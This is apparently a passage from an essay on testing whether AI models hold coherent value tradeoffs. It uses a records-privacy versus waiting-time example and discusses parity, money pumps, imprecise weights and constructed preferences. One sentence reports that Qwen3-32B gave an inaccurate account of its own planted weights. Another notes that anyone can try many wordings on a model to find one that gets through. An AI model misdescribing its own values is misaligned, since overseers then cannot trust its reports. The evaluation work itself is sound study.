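Even an answer of "equal" is ambiguous. Philosophers have long argued that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Joseph Raz called such options incommensurable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Incommensurable Values*). Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, points out that no scale, not even an ordinal one, can then represent the comparison. A program that fits utilities to forced choices will still assign each option a number.

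The main argument for such cases is the small-improvement argument. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) describes someone choosing between careers in corporate law and philosophy, neither of which seems better. If the two were exactly equal, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make law the better career. It doesn't seem to, so the careers were not equal.

One objection is that the chooser doesn't know which career is better. Chang replies with the example of someone comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of tea. She can judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. She isn't missing any fact about her own taste. Others blame vague language, because "better" has no sharp boundary in their view. Chang rejects this too and concludes that the drinks are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside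 better, worse and equal.

She argues that such options are still comparable. We may be unable to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the bad one, each slightly worse than the last. It would be odd if one tiny step in that series made comparison with Mozart impossible.

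The test requires three questions for the records system. Option A spares 100 people a wait by exposing 1,200 more records. Option A+ improves on A by exposing only 1,100 more. Option B leaves things as they are.

1. Is A or B better, or neither?
2. Is A+ or A better, or neither?
3. Is A+ or B better, or neither?

A model with an incomplete preference answers "neither", "A+" and "neither". No value function can produce those answers, because if A and B have equal value and A+ is worth more than A, then A+ must be worth more than B. The second question is essential because a model that overlooked the 100 records, or treated them as too few to matter, would answer "neither" there as well. None of the studies described so far asked a model all three questions.

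Forced choices can provide similar evidence without a neutral option. Under the logit curve used earlier for these offers, a model that is indifferent at 1,200 records accepts 62% of the time at 1,100 and 73% at 1,000. If its preference is incomplete, its acceptance rate may instead stay flat across the whole band and change sharply at the edges. These edges distinguish a band of ties from a refusal to trade, because a model that always accepts at 800 records and always rejects at 1,500 is still comparing privacy with delay, if only roughly.

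### Whether incoherent choosers can be exploited

Economists and philosophers often treat incoherence as a fault because others can exploit it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. For prestige, she prefers the full post to the associate post and the associate post to the assistant post, but she prefers the assistant post to the full post because it pays so much more. The dean charges her $20 for each move to a post she prefers. After three moves, she is back in her original post and has paid $60.

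The story isn't convincing as it stands, because a chooser who knew the dean's plan could stop halfway. Gustafsson therefore constructs a version that works against someone who knows the plan. The academic holds the full professorship, and the dean announces three offers in advance. First, she can pay $20 to keep her post and receive no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she refuses all three, she keeps the full professorship without paying.

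She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take the assistant post, since she prefers it to the full one. At the second, her real choice is therefore between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate one. At the first, her real choice is between the full post minus $20 and the associate post, so she pays. She loses money she could have kept, even though she foresaw each step.

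Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. The official's contradictory chain consisted of trades she considered even, so she could decline them. But the contradiction of 1,000 records leaves room to improve each trade by 300:

- She exposes 2,700 more records to spare 167 people a wait, when she would have accepted 3,000.
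- She lets those people wait again to save £2 million, and 300 fewer records are exposed.
- She spends the £2 million on protecting 2,300 records, when 2,000 would have been enough.

She now strictly prefers every trade, and the round still leaves 100 more records exposed. This works only if 300 records are enough to break each tie, which they may not be if her preferences are incomplete.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences needn't be exploitable. He disputes a common claim in AI safety that sufficiently advanced systems must behave as if they maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. He finds that none of the theorems people cite for this claim proves it. The best-known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, assumes complete preferences and doesn't involve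 exploitation.

A model with incomplete preferences can make a series of swaps that leaves it with a worse option. Suppose it has no preference between design A, which exposes 2,000 records and makes 300 people wait, and design C, which costs the same but exposes 4,400 records and makes 100 people wait. It might swap A for C. It might then swap C for a version of A that exposes 2,100 records, because it has no preference between those two either. It would end up with 100 more exposed records than it started with and no improvement in wait or cost.

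The model doesn't have to make both swaps, though. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option if it has already turned down one that it prefers. After giving up A, it would refuse the worse version of A. This policy never requires the model to act against a preference, as long as it can foresee the offers and its strict preferences are transitive, meaning that if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also strictly prefers X to Z.

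Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind because he thinks only the options still available should guide a choice. He treats an option given up earlier as a sunk cost. He then describes a longer series of offers in which a cautious chooser with incomplete preferences has to pay at the first step. That argument relies on ten principles, and someone who thinks past refusals can reasonably guide later choices will reject at least one of them. The disagreement seems to be about whether past refusals can play this role, and I see no decisive argument on either side.

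The policy also requires information about which options the model has turned down. A model that handles each request in a fresh context lacks this information, so it could switch from A to C to the worse version of A even if nobody was trying to exploit it. Both authors would blame this loss on the missing information, not the preferences. An agency would still lose the records, but it could prevent this by giving the model a log of earlier decisions.

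The dispute affects how seriously an evaluator should take a failed check. A cycle of strict preferences is a defect whichever side is right, because Thornley's defence doesn't cover it, but a band of ties is a defect only if Gustafsson is right.

### Weights as a range

If a model has no exact rate for trading one value against another, a method that always returns an exact rate will produce a spurious one. Troffaes and Sahlin (2017), in *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, avoid this by letting respondents leave comparisons partly unanswered and keeping every set of weights that fits the answers they gave.

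The official compares a guaranteed reduction in the number of people waiting, from 500 to none, with a gamble that has some chance of reducing the number of exposed records from 10,000 to none and otherwise changes nothing. Her ordinary swing score of 60 for waiting means that she considers the two options equally good when that chance is 60%. Her answer can also reflect her attitude to risk. In the imprecise version, she might prefer the guaranteed reduction when the chance is 45% or less, prefer the gamble when it is 70% or more, and have no preference in between.

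The weight on waiting is then between 0.45 and 0.70 times the weight on exposure, so a wrongful wait is worth between 9 and 14 records. Suppose she also sets the weight on cost between 0.15 and 0.25 times the weight on exposure. Since the weights sum to 1, the weight on exposure must be between 0.51 and 0.63.

These weights can still settle some decisions. Design A exposes 3,000 fewer records than design B but makes 200 more people wait, so A is better if a wait is worth less than 15 records, as it is at every rate from 9 to 14. The choice between A and C depends on whether a wait is worth more or less than 12 records, so the weights do not settle it.

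A wide range isn't a contradiction, so the analyst checks for one by then asking how much more the swing in waiting matters than the swing in cost. The first two answers imply a ratio between 1.8 (0.45/0.25) and 4.7 (0.70/0.15), so a third answer outside that range would contradict them.

| Her direct answer, waiting compared with cost | Weights that fit all three answers | Records per wrongful wait |
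|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 6 times | The same set as before | 9 to 14 |
| 4 to 5 times | A smaller set | 12 to 14 |
| 6 to 7 times | None | None |

The answer "1.5 to 6" is vague but coherent. The answer "6 to 7" is much more precise, but no weights satisfy both it and her other answers. The answer "4 to 5" narrows the range enough to show that C is at least as good as A.

*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* used the method with a crayfish specialist to compare six ways of dealing with an invasive species in Sweden. The specialist's answers narrowed the weight on cost only to between 0.01 and 0.04, and the chances of success were also uncertain. The analysis still ruled out two of the six options, and a finer version ruled out a third. The three remaining options included doing nothing, which the managers had chosen. The specialist answered only the minimum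 number of questions, so the study couldn't detect contradictions. The paper recommends asking more questions and raising any inconsistency with the expert.

The evaluator can get a model's range from offers that allow the answer "neither is clearly better". The lower end is the largest number of extra records the model reliably accepts for each person spared a wait, and the upper end is the smallest number it reliably rejects. A bias towards "no" would shift both ends, so half of the offers should reverse the trade by making people wait to protect records.

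The evaluator has to take the ranges from the model's answers without widening them afterwards, because any contradiction disappears if the ranges are wide enough. The official's colleague gave ratios of 2, 3 and 1.5, which become consistent if we stretch each one by a factor of 1.59 in both directions. That factor is a useful measure of how badly her answers conflict, but she didn't give the stretched ranges herself. The results should also include the width of the ranges, because a respondent who answers "anything from 0 to 10,000 records" can never contradict herself.

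### Preferences made by the question

Psychologists offer a more radical explanation: there may be no stable preference to measure until someone asks. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed studies in which equivalent ways of asking produced different answers, as when people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. He concluded that people often construct preferences when questioned instead of revealing ones they already had, and he asked in what sense preferences exist if different methods order the options differently.

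Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, then returned to where they had started. The shift had disappeared after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The researchers infer that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and aren't bound by them later. But the return to a baseline also suggests that something more lasting underlies these temporary preferences.

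An evaluator can look for the same pattern in a model by asking for swing scores twice, once right after a choice in the same context and once in a fresh context. If the scores favour the chosen design only in the first case, choosing it caused the shift.

Some results already look like cases of models constructing their preferences when asked. Their ratings of sums of money changed when all the sums appeared in one list, and the dollar-valuation study produced conflicting prices.

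Methods can also disagree because one of them is inaccurate, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that the model constructs its weights in response to the questions. Partway through its training, for example, Qwen3-32B had stable planted weights that it described inaccurately. To distinguish the two explanations, an evaluator can test how well each method's weights predict what the model does in its actual job. If the weights from choices predict well and the stated weights don't, the questionnaire is the inaccurate method. If each set predicts only answers to its own kind of question, construction is the better explanation.

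### Whether human incoherence is an excuse

People also give incoherent answers on the range, splitting and method checks. A failed check therefore doesn't show that a model has no values, or that it would decide worse than the official it replaces.

But the reply assumes that people and models fail in the same way and to the same degree, and few studies have given both the same test. When Meyer and colleagues did so, the content of the statements explained most of the differences between people, while bias explained most of the differences between models. But in the study of life stories, people answered more erratically than GPT-5.4. A model can be less noisy than a person but more biased, which matters when it makes thousands of decisions. If a thousand officials had rates scattered around 12 records per wait with a standard deviation of 6, their average would be within about 0.4 of 12.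 A single model with a rate of 7.5 would make the same error in every case. People share some biases too, so their errors wouldn't cancel as fully as in this example.

People can also correct themselves. When an analyst shows the official that her answers conflict, she can reconsider and apply the revised rate from then on. A model may revise its answer just as sensibly, but the revision is lost when the context ends unless the developer puts the new rate into the prompt or trains the model on it. The triage experiments suggest that only some models closely follow such instructions in the prompt.

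A model is also easier to probe for weaknesses than an official is. Anyone with access to a copy of the model can try the same request in 200 different wordings to find one that works, which an applicant can't do with an official. Such a search might find weaknesses like the one in the hotel experiments, where longer descriptions raised the value that models put on a feature.

Human performance is a fair standard for judging whether a model is unusually incoherent, but not for judging whether a particular rate is precise enough for an agency to use. If two methods give 7.5 and 12 records per wait, design A beats design B at both rates, because the preferred design changes only at 15. If it changed at 10, the two rates would favor different designs, and the choice would be unresolved even if the official's own answers were just as far apart.
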